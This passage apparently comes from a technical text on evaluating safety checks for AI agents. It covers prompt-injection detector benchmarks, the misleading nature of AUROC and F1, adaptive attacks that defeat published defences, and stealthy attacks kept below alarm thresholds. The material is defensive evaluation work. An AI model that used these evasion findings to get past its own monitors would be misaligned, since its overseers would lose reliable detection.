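Testing under changed conditions shows whether the threshold still works on correct but unfamiliar inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors, small classifiers that screen text before a language model reads it. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98, where 1 is perfect, on test data from the same source as its training data, but it flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in normal use. Training on more harmless but suspicious-looking examples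 almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but not on the prompts from public collections.

When Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company that retrains such a detector therefore has to set its threshold again.

### How a high score can hide a poor check

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a corrupted input scores higher than a correct one. The detection scores for ACTUS and the robot-arm check are AUROCs. The measure averages over every possible threshold, including ones with unacceptably high false-alarm rates.

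Suppose a company tests the stock check on 1,000 correct reports and 100 false ones. For 50 of the correct reports, the residuals are 60 units or more because customers returned goods on those days and the stock equation leaves out returns. The other 950 correct reports have residuals below 20 units, and the false reports have residuals between 20 and 40. Every false report scores higher than 950 of the 1,000 correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 10 correct reports may trigger an alarm, so the threshold has to be above 60 units and the check catches none of the false reports.

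Now suppose another check scores 80 of the false reports above every correct one and scores the other 20 at random. Its AUROC is lower:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, it catches about 80% of the false reports. The AUROC does not reveal the stock check's problem, which is easy to fix by adding returns to the equation.

The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on how many of the test inputs are corrupted. A check with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has an F1 score of 0.95 if half the inputs are corrupted. If only 1% are corrupted, about 16% of its alarms are real and the score falls to 0.28.

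### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) examines whether benchmark scores predict how well a prompt-injection detector works inside an agent, covering 15 detectors and three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agent tasks, such as banking or customer service. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code, some with inserted instructions.

The researcher ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a language model to get outputs that were certain to be harmless. The researcher then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo reformats long passages. A company can make the same comparison with its own tools for the first two stages of a test.

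The table gives results for six of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged (default setting) | AgentDojo tasks blocked (default setting) | AgentDojo attacks detected at 1% false alarms | τ-bench attacks detected at 1% | BIPIA attacks detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
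| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo, despite an AUROC of 0.83 there. On the AgentDojo test set that mixed harmless and injected outputs, PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 each flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs at their default settings. Across all 15 detectors and both agent benchmarks, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to 93%. When Sheltron also received the user's request, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

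PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. The data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and although the test used different attacks, they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that the researcher planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing these attacks and 55.8% of those containing attacks absent from its training data, so training on an attack's wording did not help. The researcher found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the agent benchmarks, but that training data did include text that looks like tool output.

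Detectors' ranks by detection rate on BIPIA were almost unrelated to their ranks on AgentDojo (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28, though it was 0.67 for ranks by false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates on ordinary text did not reliably predict those on agent tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

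These detection rates probably overstate how well the checks would work in real use. The researcher chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, and the attacks did not adapt to the checks. The thresholds are also imprecise, because 1% of AgentDojo's 585 harmless outputs is only about six. For example, the detection rate for one language model used as a judge was 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

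### Attackers who adapt

A test against a fixed list of attacks shows only how the check handles that list. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences of language models with attacks adapted to each, and none was robust. In a small example from his own software, Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports that a detector that compares text with known attacks caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 once the attacker knew which words the detector treated as similar.

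A test's result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a claim of robustness means little without that number. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it at most 150 times, but only 66% with the full budget.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, measured how much the search method matters for agents that use a learned world model. They compared three automated searches for small image changes that would reduce the agent's reward. The table gives the average loss of reward for DreamerV3, normalised so that different tasks can be combined:

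| Search method | 26 Atari games | 20 control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.352 |
| Adapted from an earlier automated search | 0.497 | 0.319 |
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.682 |

A tester who used only random search would have found about half the damage or less. WMAttack took longer to run, and a better search might find even more. The experiments tested agents rather than plausibility checks, but a weak search would also make a check look better than it is.

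A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of safety. When Dhouib and colleagues ran an automated attack on a model they had trained to resist injections, the search received no signal about which attempts were better, so it could not improve them. They declined to report the failure as evidence of robustness. The adaptive test of the robot-arm check was more informative because it showed that attacks became less effective as they became harder to detect.

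Limits on an agent's actions need adaptive tests too. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to every tool call. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed around the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and one handwritten attack template.

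### Measuring the harm an undetected attacker can do

The detection rate is the wrong measure for an attacker who can always stay below the threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this on a room-sized water treatment plant in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). A pump adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. The researchers falsified the pH sensor, then the pump's status reports, and tried several random attacks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test had a detection rate of 100% on these attacks.

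In the next scenario, the attacker knew the model, the test and the threshold, and always sent the most harmful reading that would not trigger an alarm, so the detection rate was zero by design. With a linear model of the plant, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

Urbina and colleagues therefore proposed comparing checks on a graph with two axes:

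- The horizontal axis is the average time between false alarms. The tester runs the check on data without attacks and divides the length of the recording by the number of alarms.
- The vertical axis is the greatest harm per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. The tester calculates the worst readings that the same threshold allows.

Each threshold gives one point, and the better check allows less harm for the same time between false alarms. The stock check gives a simple example. For a thief who can alter only the stock reading, the largest hidden errors after 30 days are:

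| Average time between false alarms | Single-reading threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 168 days | 330 units | 76 units |
| 465 days | 368 units | 80 units |
| 1,277 days | 403 units | 84 units |

The CUSUM is better at every false-alarm rate. Making its false alarms almost eight times rarer adds only 8 units of hidden error, so the company has little reason to choose a strict limit. Measuring the detection rate on fixed attacks would not show this.

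Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage in a water tank that an attacker tried to overflow by reporting a falsely low level. A threshold on single readings prevented a spill only if it was strict enough to cause many false alarms, while a CUSUM prevented one with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That rate is estimated from only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

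False alarms and the harm from attacks are hard to measure well in one place. Data from a working plant give the most realistic false alarms, but nobody can safely attack the plant to measure harm. A simulation allows any attack but has less realistic false alarms, and a test plant is a compromise between the two.

The designer also has to decide what counts as harm. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) proposes measuring it by the probability that the system leaves its safe region, which suits a machine with a hard limit. For the purchasing agent, the cost of wrong orders would be a more useful measure. The calculation should include attacks that pass as normal false alarms, which *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls hidden attacks. The designer must also specify which inputs the attacker controls, because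 a thief who can also alter the receiving log can do unlimited harm.

### When a claimed gain is too large

A reviewer can sometimes doubt a check's reported result without attacking the check. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting these examples is closely linked to classifying them correctly, though many researchers had expected detection to be much easier.

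Suppose a detector can handle any change up to size ε. It labels the original image correctly, and it either rejects a changed image or labels that correctly too. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that gives correct labels for changes up to ε/2:

1. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

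The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct. Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two.

Tramèr used this result to test published claims. One detector for small colour photographs misclassified 5% of ordinary images, rejected up to 20% of them, and missed up to 19% of attacks with changes up to size 4. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector handles at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of images correctly. The result then implies a classifier that is 56% accurate against changes of size 2, while the best one Tramèr knew of was 10% accurate. Either the detector implied a major, unrecognized advance in classification, or its developers tested it with attacks that were too weak.

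The claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. Tramèr could not apply the test to detectors whose developers reported only an AUROC, which is another reason to ask for false-alarm and detection rates.

The argument gives reason to doubt such a detector but doesn't disprove the claims made for it. Searching all the nearby images would take far too long in practice, so a detector could be as good as claimed if extra computing time makes classifiers much more robust. Tramèr thought this unlikely, because a shortage of training data seemed to be the main obstacle. But Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that extra computation after receiving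 the input can make a defence stronger.

The proof also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because it adds two distances, and the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't allow that step. Comparing a check that has a trusted reference with published classifiers is unfair to the check, since those classifiers receive only the image. Both limits apply to the robot-arm check, so neither the proof nor the comparison is a reason to doubt its high scores.

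### Results to ask for

A reviewer deciding whether an agent can rely on a check should ask for:

- the number of clean readings in the test, the conditions in which the tester collected them, and the false-alarm rate per reading and per task
- the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, with its margin of error and a threshold chosen before the test
- separate detection rates for each type and size of error, including the smallest error that would do serious harm
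- results on the agent's own tools or sensors, and an account of any overlap between the test data and the training data
- the false-alarm rate after each expected change in conditions, with the threshold unchanged
- what the adaptive attacker knew, which inputs the attacker could alter, and how many attempts the attacker made
- the greatest harm an undetected attacker could do at the chosen time between false alarms
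- what the agent did after each alarm, and whether its response to a false alarm was safe
- the agent's task success with and without the check, both when inputs were corrupted and when nothing was wrong
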